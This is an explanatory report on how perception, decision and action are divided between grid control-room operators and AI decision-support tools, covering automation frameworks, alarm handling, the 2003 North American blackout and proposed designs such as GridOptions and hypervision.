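# Human oversight of AI decision support in electricity grid control rooms: how perception, decision and action are divided between operator and system

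## What grid operators do and where AI tools enter their work

In an electricity grid control room, a small team monitors and controls the power network of a district, region or country, day and night. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and each line and transformer can carry only so much power before it overheats. The people on shift, called operators, keep the network within these limits by switching equipment remotely, instructing power stations and telephoning other control rooms. Software has supported them for decades. Marot, Kelly and colleagues note in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (2022) that many control systems still follow a design based on the requirements of the late 1960s. Utilities and research laboratories are now adding AI tools that forecast power flows, filter alarms and propose remedies, while the operators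 remain responsible for the network.

### The control room and the people in it

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the organisation that runs the high-voltage grid, which carries power over long distances, often across an entire country. Distribution companies deliver the power to homes and businesses at medium and low voltage. Sweden has one TSO and about 170 distribution companies, according to *Being in Control*, a thesis on control room work in the Nordic countries (Svensson, 2025). A TSO's control room operators manage a meshed network in which one failure can push power onto lines far away, so they have to monitor the whole region and coordinate with neighbouring operators. Distribution operators traditionally managed networks where power flowed one way, from the transmission grid to the customer, and where most faults stayed local.

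*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) counts 180 utilities that operate transmission equipment in North America. Eighteen reliability coordinators each oversee a wide area and can order the utilities in it to act.

At the Nordic transmission system operators (TSOs) that Svensson surveyed, the control room has four roles. Balancing engineers keep the grid's frequency within its permitted band. Switching engineers open and close lines for maintenance or after a disturbance. Power system analysts monitor the security limits and recalculate how much power the grid can transfer, and an engineer on duty is responsible for the whole operation. A mid-sized American control room looks similar, with a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor sitting in front of a wall-sized diagram of the network. Thousands of measurements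 arrive every few seconds through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects readings from substations and sends commands back to them.

Grid operators do much of their work by talking to other people. In a report for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, Anderson and colleagues found that operators carry out most control actions themselves, in spoken coordination with field crews and other control centres. Some equipment cannot be controlled remotely, so a crew has to drive out and turn a crank. In the Nordic countries, operators have activated one kind of balancing reserve mainly by telephone, but an automated market is now replacing this practice.

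Most American operators come from line crews, substations or naval reactors rather than engineering degrees. Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new technology and as people who think of each transformer as an individual, with its own sound and vibration. No database holds this knowledge of the equipment, which affects what a tool could replace.

### Congestion, the N-1 rule and remedial actions

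Congestion occurs when a line or transformer carries, or is forecast to carry, more than its permitted load. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree it short-circuits. Three such contacts set off the blackout of August 2003 in north-eastern North America. When a line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

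For example, two identical parallel lines might connect a windy region to a city, each carrying 350 megawatts (MW), or 70 per cent of its 500 MW limit. If one line trips, all 700 MW move to the other, which then runs at 140 per cent. The grid therefore already breaks the N-1 rule, even though every reading on the screen looks normal.

A remedial action is a step that removes such a violation. The operator can have wind farms in the region reduce their output by 200 MW and power stations near the city produce 200 MW more, a change known as redispatch. The operator can also reroute power by switching. For example, if a third, longer route between the two places is disconnected at one substation, connecting it costs nothing, and the surviving line stays within its limit after a trip if the new route would take at least 200 MW. The table shows the change in generation.

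| Situation | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action | 350 MW (70%) | 350 MW (70%) |
| Line 1 trips, no action taken | 0 | 700 MW (140%) |
| After moving 200 MW of generation | 250 MW (50%) | 250 MW (50%) |
| Line 1 trips after the move | 0 | 500 MW (100%) |

Anderson and colleagues describe a nearly identical case on a simulated network, where one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two run near 70 per cent. An experienced operator adds 70 and 70 and expects either line to be overloaded by 40 per cent if the other failed. The software calculates 34.8 per cent, presumably because some of the diverted power takes other routes. The operator's estimate is accurate enough to identify the problem, but the software's figure is the one to use for sizing the remedy.

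Operators generally try free actions first, such as switching lines or voltage-control equipment. They change generation next, because this moves power stations away from the cheapest schedule. Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, comes last. In June 2022, after a storm had taken out dozens of lines in Ohio, operators checked what five losses at once would do and called for 500 MW of load shedding to prevent a cascade. The reliability coordinator had cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages before the storm. During the storm, its staff and the utility's operators stayed on the phone to compare equipment ratings before each step.

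### The automation already in place

Automatic systems do much of this work today. Protection relays in substations disconnect equipment during a fault or severe overload without an operator's approval. Auto-reclosing reconnects a line after a temporary fault, such as one caused by lightning. Automatic generation control continually adjusts the output of power stations to maintain the grid's frequency and the agreed power exchanges with neighbouring areas. Operators can supervise these systems and correct their settings, but they do not take part in each action.

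State estimation and contingency analysis only calculate. Field measurements contain gaps and errors, so the state estimator computes the most consistent picture of the whole network, including places where a meter has failed. Contingency analysis starts from that picture, removes one element, recalculates all the flows, lists any violations, then restores the element and goes on to the next. A single run for the western grid of the United States can cover more than 9,000 cases. American standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities make one every five minutes.

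The operator decides how to respond to the list of violations. Sometimes a case has no mathematical solution, which can mean an error in the model or a real voltage collapse, and the operator usually phones an engineer to find out which. The method compares the grid before and after a loss, on the assumption that the transition between the two is stable. It also does not generally model cascades, since equipment that would trip next stays in the calculation. Operators who rely on the results need to know this, but Anderson and colleagues observe that users often neglect such limits or do not fully understand them.

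Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, also found little connection between the tools, so staff read each output separately and draw the conclusion themselves. They usually judge risk without dedicated software. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms when staff have several urgent tasks to attend to. Marot and colleagues put the practical limit for working across separate applications in this way at about ten.

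### What the newer AI tools add

AI tools are meant to fill this gap. Contingency analysis shows which losses would cause trouble. Newer decision-support tools go further by sorting the incoming information before the operator sees it or proposing what to do about it, but they leave the choice to the operator. For instance, GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch-German TSO TenneT, recommends ways of relieving congestion.

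Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, yet in 2024 Anderson and colleagues knew of few, if any, in use in control rooms. They explain that a learning system needs examples that resemble the cases it will handle, but every switching action and outage changes the layout of the grid. Conventional contingency analysis avoids this problem because it solves the physical equations again for the current layout.

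AI use has since grown, though much of it is outside the operator's immediate work. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

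Work on real-time support is mostly experimental. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research prototype that joins a language model to a digital twin, a computer model of the network, to support decisions in TSO control rooms. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for operators through its Genesis Mission, as Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to test systems that triage information during storms and attacks. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, they chose to combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge of physics in the hope of reducing the false statements that language models produce.

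### Why the operator's load is growing

Engineers designed the grid for steady flows from large power stations to consumers. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, which changes the flows, so a corrective action that suited the morning forecast may be wrong by noon. Operators may need to recalculate, and perhaps act again, each time the forecast is revised.

More lines would restore the margin, but they are slow to build and unpopular. Marot and colleagues conclude that operators will have to get more out of the existing grid and run it closer to its limits. Construction also adds to operators' work, because connecting a new wind farm often means taking existing lines out of service, and upgrades to substation equipment have greatly increased the number of alarms. Markets have also sped up. The Nordic TSOs are moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, which increases the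 number of periods per day from 24 to 96.

Managing grid congestion in the European Union cost €4.3 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. The measures involved 60 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as Austria uses in a year, and ACER expects reliance on them to grow. Strategic Energy, a trade publication, cites the same report as finding that more than 60 per cent of the grid projects under review were late. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) links a lack of grid capacity to rising congestion in many regions of the world.

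The rise is not steady. In Germany, the volume of congestion measures fell by about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, according to SMARD, the German regulator's data platform. SMARD also notes that congestion is spreading into the distribution networks, where small solar and wind installations have multiplied. Distribution network operators now face power that flows in both directions. *Situation Awareness and Automation in the Electric Grid Control Room* (2015), a study with utilities in Vermont, noted that hardly anyone had examined how this affects operators' decisions.

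Money and energy are rough measures of workload, since one long redispatch order can move as much energy as many short ones. Evidence about the work itself comes mainly from the people who do it. Svensson interviewed 18 specialists from power production and transmission and received questionnaires from 15 TSO operators. They described a move from monitoring to action as the system became more volatile. The sample is small and nobody counted decisions per shift, but the accounts are consistent with what one would expect from the physics and the market rules.

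### Situation awareness

To act on any of this, operators need situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the simulated case of the three parallel lines, perception is noticing that one line is white on the display, which means it is out of service, and that the bars for the other two stand at 70 per cent. Comprehension is realising that each of these two is now the other's only close backup. Projection is working out that if one of them tripped, the other would be loaded to 140 per cent and would trip as well.

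The levels can fail separately. A reading of zero on a line may mean an open breaker or a broken sensor, and experienced operators routinely check which. In Svensson's example, generation drops suddenly. The drop is easy to see, but the operator has to work out whether a machine has failed or the weather has changed. A failed machine is a single loss, while falling wind may also reduce output at other wind farms, so the operator needs to identify the cause correctly to project what will happen next.

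Operators build this awareness largely by working through problems. According to Anderson and colleagues, they match the present situation to earlier ones, settle on one candidate action, test it mentally and then in software, and look for another only if it fails. An optimisation program compares many options at once and may well find a better one. But operators who receive only the answer skip the steps that would have helped them understand the situation, and may be less able to notice when the answer is wrong.

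In *The Future Role of Human Operators in Highly Automated Electric Power Systems*, Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues (2019) ask whether safe operation needs human guidance at all. Marot and colleagues keep the operator and suggest, as a rule of thumb, automating tedious work that adds nothing to situation awareness, such as logging and reporting. Such work can be hard to identify. Svensson warns that automation may reduce what operators hear from field crews, who serve as their eyes and ears, so even a routine call that seems replaceable by an automatic message may add to situation awareness. Dividing the work therefore requires knowing which parts of perceiving, deciding and acting a machine can take over while the operator remains able to oversee it.

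## Schemes for dividing cognitive work between people and machines

Since the early 1950s, psychologists and engineers have proposed schemes for deciding which parts of a task a machine should take over. The early schemes came from air traffic control and undersea work. Researchers have applied the later ones to grid control rooms, including the one where TenneT's operators use GridOptions.

### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

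In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could use such a list to assign each control-room task to whichever does it better. Contingency analysis would go to the machine, since no person could work through 9,000 possible losses in the few minutes between runs.

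Such a list goes out of date as machines improve. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, count finding patterns in large datasets among the strengths of AI. They reserve understanding context, ethical reasoning and adapting to new situations for people. They also require that the tasks left to a person form a role that makes sense to that person, which comparing abilities cannot ensure.

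Fitts's list also assigns each task entirely to the person or the machine, although a computer can do part of a task. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea equipment, described ten levels between fully manual and fully automatic work. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ in how much the person learns about it afterwards, up to level 10, where the computer ignores the person.

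A single step on this scale can change what happens in a control room. Suppose a tool recommends opening a breaker while the operator is on the telephone to a field crew and does not respond. At level 5 the breaker stays closed because the tool needs the operator's approval, but at level 6 it opens once the time allowed for a veto has passed.

Graded scales are still common. Car makers and regulators use one for self-driving vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies a five-level scale to AI agents, from those that act only on the user's command to those that the user can only monitor.

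### The four stages, applied to a congestion tool

A single level of automation does not show which part of the work the computer does. Contingency analysis, for example, performs a large calculation but never suggests a remedy, so it would be at level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same level as a paper diagram of the network. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so every system is described by four levels instead of one.

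The GridOptions tool, for example, looks for congestion in forecasts for the next 24 hours and proposes switching actions at substations to relieve it. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that transmission system operators have made little use of these free actions because the number of possible combinations is so large. An optimisation program searches the combinations for distinct plans that balance grid security and switching complexity in different ways. The operator then compares the advantages and drawbacks of several plans. The table compares the tool's profile with those of two older systems.

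| Stage | Contingency analysis | GridOptions | Protection relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic | Mostly automatic; the operator selects the day and the version of the data | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Deciding | Operator | The tool proposes several plans; the operator chooses | Automatic |
| Acting | Operator | Operator | Automatic |

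*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) states that the operator takes all the decisions when using GridOptions. The operator does make the final choice, but the program has already done a large part of the choosing by discarding nearly every possible combination before the operator sees the remaining few. The boundary between analysis and decision is therefore less clear than the table suggests.

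### Objections to levels and stages

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. Grid operation supports this point. An operator with contingency analysis has more automation than one with only a wall diagram, and also more control, because the analysis reveals dangers that the readings do not show.

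The paper is less convincing when it extends the criticism to the four stages, which it interprets as implying that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and that decision can be not to automate a function at all.

A harder problem is that a control room runs many automatic systems at once. While an operator considers a plan from GridOptions, automatic generation control is adjusting power stations, the state estimator is correcting measurements, and a relay may disconnect the line that the plan was meant to protect. No single number can describe this combination. Four numbers for each system describe it better, but they do not show which systems depend on another's output or the order in which they act.

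Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that it leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate. In an example from air traffic control, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, note that a controller who directs each aircraft individually can handle about 7 to 15 at a time, far too few for a city full of delivery drones. If software kept the drones apart, the controller would instead manage no-fly areas, emergencies and the overall volume of traffic. Removing the automated tasks from the old job description would not reveal these new ones.

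*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends stages and levels against the engineer David Kaber, who had questioned how useful they are to designers. Wickens combines stage and level into an overall degree of automation and describes a trade-off in which, broadly, a higher degree helps while the automation works but makes its failures harder to handle. He claims to answer only some of Kaber's concerns. The four stages remain a quick and useful way to describe what a new tool does, but designers need something else to see how the work of several people and machines fits together over time.

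### The six levels of cognitive control

Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson published the Joint Control Framework in 2021 to describe such combinations. It places each perception, decision and action of human and machine on a timeline, at one of six levels of cognitive control. These levels distinguish kinds of work, from handling a particular object to judging what sort of situation has arisen. Unlike levels of automation, they do not describe how much a machine does. The grid examples below mostly follow Viebahn and colleagues.

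| Level | Question | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | Congestion, a voltage problem or planned maintenance |
| 5. Goals | What do we want to achieve? | Avoid overloads; have a backup plan ready |
| 4. Values | How well are we achieving it, and what would we trade for it? | Loading as a percentage of the limit; safety before cost |
| 3. Generic plan | What type of plan would achieve it? | A reusable way to reconfigure a substation and relieve a region |
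| 2. Implementation | How do we carry out the plan here? | The order of the switching steps; the current limit of a particular breaker |
| 1. Physical | Which object, where, and in what state? | An open breaker; a telephone instruction to close it |

The top two levels concern why people act, the middle two concern what they are trying to achieve, and the bottom two concern how they do it. Neighbouring levels are easy to confuse. Avoiding overloads is a goal, while deciding how much to spend on redispatch to keep a line below 90 per cent is a matter of values. "Split the substation so that less power takes the northern route" is a generic plan that an operator can reuse. It becomes an implementation when someone works out which breakers to operate today, in what order, and whom to call.

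Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) point out in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that both people and machines can work at any level. An optimisation program that weighs security against complexity works at the level of values, even though people chose the weights. The levels also apply to the operator's own situation. Workload belongs at the level of values, and the number of colleagues one person can telephone at once constrains implementation.

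### Perception, decision and action points on the Score

The framework breaks an episode of work into perception points, where a person or machine takes in information; decision points, where they decide something; and action points, where they change something. The analyst plots these points on a chart called the Score, after a musical score, with time running from left to right and the six levels from bottom to top. Each point is drawn as a dot, although a real decision may take minutes.

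Lundberg and colleagues drew up a Score in four steps:

1. Choose which process to follow, and which people and systems to include.
2. Place the perceptions, decisions and actions in order of time, with a note on each.
3. Divide the timeline into shorter episodes.
4. Check each point and move it to the correct level.

A simple analysis records only the order of the points, and a fuller one takes exact times from a recording. Analysts can also draw a Score for a tool that does not exist yet and later compare it with what operators actually do. The result depends heavily on what analysts choose to include. Lundberg and colleagues left out the internal workings of the automated system in their drone study, whereas Koster and colleagues plot the AI's points and add two types of point for when it presents results or suggests something. Viebahn and colleagues give the software a separate row, so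 that opening a table does not count as an action on the grid.

The Score removes two of the difficulties with stages and levels. Any number of automatic systems can share one timeline, and the work that remains for the operator appears on it in sequence. But it takes much more effort to produce than a four-row profile, and the analyst has to infer most decisions because a recording captures only what operators click and say.

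### An overload in five steps

This scenario uses the two parallel lines from the N-1 example, with the third route disconnected at one substation. A decision-support tool monitors the area. The times are invented.

1. At 14:00 the tool reads the flow on both lines and the open breaker on the third route. This is a perception at the physical level.
2. At 14:01 the operator sees a warning that the loss of either line would load the other to 140 per cent. The operator is perceiving a performance indicator, which belongs to the level of values.
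3. At 14:02 the operator concludes that this is real congestion and not a faulty measurement. This decision is about frames.
4. At 14:05 the operator compares two plans from the tool and prefers connecting the third route, which is free, to paying for redispatch. The decision weighs cost and security, so it is about values.
5. At 14:08 the operator closes the breaker by remote control, which is an action at the physical level.

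In the Score below, P, D and A stand for perception, decision and action.

| Level | 14:00 | 14:01 | 14:02 | 14:05 | 14:08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | | | D (operator) | | |
| 5. Goals | | | | | |
| 4. Values | | P (operator) | | D (operator) | |
| 3. Generic plan | | | | | |
| 2. Implementation | | | | | |
| 1. Physical | P (tool) | | | | A (operator) |

The goals row is empty because nobody discusses goals. Everyone in the room probably takes it for granted that overloads must be avoided. The empty implementation row is more worrying because it may mean that nobody checked whether a crew was working on the third route before the breaker closed, though the operator may have checked and the analyst missed it.

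The operator also lacks independent evidence before the decision at 14:02. The operator rules out a faulty measurement, but up to that point only the tool has collected information at the physical level. If a sensor has failed and the third route is already connected, the warning is false, and the operator has seen nothing that would reveal this. A telephone call to the substation would add an operator's perception at the physical level and provide evidence on which to base the judgement. A profile of the four stages would not show this weakness, because it would record only that the tool acquires the information and the operator decides.

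### The three modes of AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, its summary on the EU research portal CORDIS, lists three ways of sharing control: full human control, human-AI co-learning and full AI-based control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) defines these three largely through the four stages.

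Under full human control, AI gathers and combines information and may propose options, but the operator carries out every action. GridOptions works this way. Operators used to devise remedies themselves, so even in this mode the machine takes over part of their work.

In co-learning, the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. They need two-way communication to keep track of what the other is doing. The AI is also supposed to learn from the operator's choices, and the operator from exploring alternatives. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that this learning may require less automation at the acting stage, where the AI would give specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify.

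In the third mode, full AI-based control, the AI performs complete functions. The name is somewhat misleading, because the operator still combines and directs these functions. In a grid, one such function might keep all the lines in a region within their limits, with the operator deciding where and when to use it. Ideally the operator never has to intervene inside the function, but if it fails, the operator must be able to take over at the finest level of detail, which could mean controlling individual breakers.

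Mussi and colleagues summarise human factors research as finding that people who only supervise soon become less vigilant and more tired, and lose skills they no longer use. They propose making the operator a "director" who actively instructs several AI agents. This should keep operators more engaged than passive monitoring does, but it does not give them practice in operating breakers.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues hold that no single division of tasks suits all situations, and they do not present the modes as stages that every control room should pass through. They hold that GridOptions should move beyond its present mode only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

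The project's researchers also use the European aviation safety agency's distinction between assistance and teaming. Information flows from the tool to the operator in assistance, and both ways over several rounds in teaming. Koster and colleagues designed examples after two sessions in which TenneT operators reasoned aloud, and the form of the exchange depends on how much time is available. In one design, the operator notices that most of the effective plans use the same configuration of one substation, fixes that configuration, and asks the AI to search again for the best setting of a second substation. The operator finds that the new results still leave some congestion, and the exchange continues.

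Teaming therefore does not have to give the machine more authority. In this design the operator still adopts or rejects every plan, as with GridOptions today, but can also direct the search, which reduces the problem of a program discarding options the operator never sees. These are still proposals, and the extra rounds take time and attention. Koster and colleagues list the large number of results an operator would have to manage as a design challenge.

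### Should people keep the higher levels?

The six levels suggest that people should do the higher-level reasoning (weighing values, setting goals and framing the situation) and machines should handle plans, implementation and physical detail. Mussi and colleagues propose a similar division, assigning speed and precision to AI and leaving judgement and ethical considerations to people. This division also fits the operator's responsibility for the network, since a TSO has to answer for decisions about acceptable risk and cost.

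However, higher-level decisions depend on lower-level facts. Viebahn and colleagues recorded three TenneT operators using GridOptions to plan for the next day, and described the typical interaction in 20 steps. The seven decisions are all at the level of values or above, and the seven perceptions are all at the level of generic plans or below. The other six steps are actions, most of which only open a table or change a view. For example, the operators looked at which lines were overloaded, and by how much compared with one another, before deciding that remedial actions were necessary.

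Three operators is a very small sample, and the researchers, who include developers of the tool and of the framework, assigned the levels themselves. Someone else might have classified "identify congestion" as a perception. Still, the operators did open the detailed tables twice, once to understand the problem and once to examine the proposed solution. They sometimes skipped the final drawing of the substation because they already knew which switching actions it would show. They were still using physical detail, but from memory, and a newcomer who had never handled such actions could not do the same.

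The drone study, an aviation simulation, contains a similar sequence. Sixteen seconds into the episode, the operator judged that two crossing delivery routes might conflict. The operator then looked up each route's speed, altitude and number of drones per minute, noticed that the routes used the same altitudes, and half a minute later made a further decision about what kind of situation it was.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that autonomy at a lower level can prevent autonomy at a higher one. If a program searches only for switching actions, an operator comparing its plans is never prompted to consider whether redispatch would be better. If the tool opens with a list of congested hours, it has already framed the situation as congestion, and the operator may overlook a more urgent voltage problem. In both cases, the operator formally keeps the decisions about values and frames, but the tool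 has already narrowed them.

Some physical work has to be automatic. A relay must disconnect a faulty line before any person could respond, so the engineers who chose its settings weighed the risks, perhaps years earlier. For slower decisions, the rule needs an addition: whoever makes the higher-level decision should be able to inspect the lower-level facts that could reverse it. In a related proposal about explanations, Mussi and colleagues suggest that an operator presented with a plan may need to know its goals, its trade-offs and the constraints on carrying it out. An operator who is expected to intervene may also need the means to adjust them.

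An operator can look at only a handful of the incoming measurements, so access to all of them would not help. Somebody has to choose which ones appear on the screen, usually before anyone knows which will matter.

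## Seeing the grid: alarms, summaries and what the operator no longer observes

Information passes through several steps between a sensor in a substation and an operator's judgement about the grid, and some of it is lost at each step. Software makes most of the choices about what to leave out.

### From the sensor to the operator

| Step | What drops out | Who could notice an error |
|---|---|---|
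| Measurement | Events between two readings, and places without a meter | A field crew or a neighbouring control room |
| State estimation | Readings that disagree with the rest | An engineer who reviews the rejected readings |
| Alarm | Every value inside its limit, even one that is rising fast | An operator watching the trend |
| Grouping and ranking | The separate messages and their order | An operator who opens the group |
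| Display | Whatever does not fit on the screen | A colleague with a different view open |
| Understanding | Whatever the operator overlooks or forgets | A colleague, or a caller from outside |

An error near the top of the table is the hardest to catch, because every later step works from the same wrong value.

To arrive at its picture of the network, the state estimator minimises the sum of the squared gaps between each reading and the value its model predicts, giving more weight to accurate meters. In the earlier example, two identical lines share the power from a windy region equally, so a single unknown flow, f, describes both. Suppose the meter on line 1 reads 350 MW, the meter on line 2 reads 0, and a third meter, on the region's total export, reads 700. With equal weights, the estimator minimises

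(350 − f)² + (0 − f)² + (700 − 2f)²

and arrives at f = 292 MW. The line 2 reading is then wrong by 292 MW, while the other two are off by 58 and 117. The program rejects the line 2 reading, solves again without it and gets 350 MW on each line, with no disagreement left. If the sensor on line 2 has failed, this is the right answer.

But suppose line 2 has really tripped, and a communication fault has frozen the other two meters at their last values. Line 1 now carries all 700 MW, but its meter still reads 350. The estimator receives the same three numbers as before, so it discards the correct reading for line 2 and keeps the outdated one for line 1. The position of the breaker on line 2 would normally reveal the trip, but if that signal is also wrong, the operator sees both lines in service.

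The alarm program compares each value with a limit. Two lines at 70 per cent set off no alarm, so only contingency analysis can warn the operator about them. Grouping software then reduces the number of messages by merging related alarms. When a line trips, it can combine the separate alarms from the breakers at both ends, the relays and the flow meters into one entry. This saves a lot of reading in a storm. However, if the software groups alarms by place and time, a second fault at the same substation a few seconds later may be hidden in the first entry.

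A warning that reaches the screen may still be false, so operators have to decide how long to check it before acting. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of that state's high-voltage grid, and its RC West division is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) sets out a rule for warnings that a single further loss could start a cascade. Staff have 15 minutes to show that the warning is wrong. If they cannot, they treat it as real, contact the utility concerned and begin with preliminary measures, such as pausing planned outages.

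### The silent alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, received no new alarms after 14:14, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the council that wrote the industry's reliability standards. About an hour and a half passed before the operators suspected the software.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland, Eastlake 5, shuts down |
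| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm system stops working, without any notice of the failure |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| 15:42 | An operator concludes that the alarm system has failed |
| 16:05 | The Sammis-Star line trips and sets off the cascade |
| 16:11 | The blackout spreads across the north-east; it affects 50 million people |

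For the first 51 minutes, the lack of alarms happened to match the grid's actual condition. *August 14th Blackout*, the official final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes a simulation of the whole eastern grid as it stood at 15:05, matched to readings at more than 1,500 locations. Investigators tested over 800 possible losses, and none broke a limit. After the first line tripped, two of the same losses would have pushed other lines past their emergency ratings. The grid now broke the N-1 rule, and the operators had 30 minutes to correct this. Their screens looked the same as before, and none of them worked out what had happened until seven minutes after the deadline.

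The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but its state estimator was not running properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes how a technician serviced a tool that updates data every five minutes and did not restore it correctly. "Thinking the system had been successfully restored, the analyst went to lunch," the investigators wrote. In Shepard's (2003) *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, a spokeswoman for the coordinator counted at least three conversations with FirstEnergy as the trouble grew. But according to Electric Energy Online, FirstEnergy's operators took in the outside reports too late to stop the cascade.

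Of the three levels of situation awareness, perception failed first for the lines, and the operators could not understand or project the effects of losses they had not seen. But they already understood the voltage problem poorly while the alarms still worked. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, records that at 13:13 a FirstEnergy operator was worried about low voltage and asked power stations for support, while dispatchers considered the voltages consistent with past ones. In May, a neighbouring utility had told FirstEnergy that nine different pairs of losses would probably lead to voltage collapse across north-east Ohio. Investigators found no trace of this in the company's seasonal studies or operating protocols.

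The interim report lists inadequate situational awareness as the first cause, whereas the final report lists inadequate understanding of the system first. The final report's order seems better, because working alarms would have shown the operators which lines they had lost but not how close the Cleveland area was to collapse. NERC refuses to count the failed alarm processor as a cause at all, because it holds that responsibility lies with the people and organisations involved. This is a reasonable judgement about blame, but it is less useful to a designer, who has to decide how operators will find out that an alarm system has stopped.

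### Out of the loop

FirstEnergy's operators depended on alarms to know when to look. Any tool that monitors the grid for the operator creates a similar dependence. People who hand over a task stop following it in detail, and if the tool fails they first have to find out what state the grid is in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Suppose an operator spends 20 minutes on the phone to a field crew while a tool merges a dozen alarms, moves one overload down the alarm list after a new forecast and moves another up. When the operator returns to the screen, the list may be correct, but the operator's picture of the grid is 20 minutes old. If the tool then stops, the operator has to reconstruct what changed and why. A few minutes with the right displays will repair this loss of awareness, whereas a deskilled operator could read the same displays and not know what they meant.

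There is little evidence from grids on how much automation affects operators' awareness. *Situation Awareness and Automation in the Electric Grid Control Room*, a Vermont study, did not establish what more automation would do, but set out a plan to measure its effect during normal shifts as the utilities modernised.

### Hypervision: a list of tasks in place of alarm screens

RTE, the French transmission system operator, wants to change what control room operators look at. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, by Marot, Rozier and colleagues, says operators currently "supervise everything" on dozens of screens. The paper's alternative, hypervision, groups the alarms, forecasts and simulation results that concern one problem into one task. The operator then works from a single list of tasks, ordered by priority.

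Each task lists the problem, such as an overloaded line, its priority and the time left to deal with it. It also gives the likely cause, related recent events, the people involved and the available remedies with their expected effects. Once the operator decides, the task records the decision. Operators can pause a task or pass it to a colleague. Ideally, most tasks come from forecasts, so that the operator can prepare before any alarm sounds.

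A task list with a single order cannot show both how soon a decision is due and how likely the problem is, so the operator needs to see the two separately. In an example from Marot and colleagues, an operator starts work at 7:00, when forecasts show possible incidents at about 8:30 in one area and 9:00 in another. The only remedy for the 8:30 incident is preventive, and the operator has a couple of minutes to start it. The 9:00 incident has three remedies that can wait until it happens. The 8:30 task therefore belongs at the top, but its forecast may be unreliable, so the operator might act unnecessarily. At 8:00 a new simulation shows that the 9:00 problem has disappeared.

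Marot and colleagues expect automatic ranking to introduce selection bias, and they want operators to be free to create, edit and reorder tasks to correct it. This helps when the operator knows something the software does not, perhaps from a telephone call, but not when a problem never became a task and nobody has mentioned it. They also hope to use anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information, to help the operator by putting the right information first. When the software puts the wrong task first, anchoring will make the mistake harder to notice. The paper presents a design but does not test its effect on awareness.

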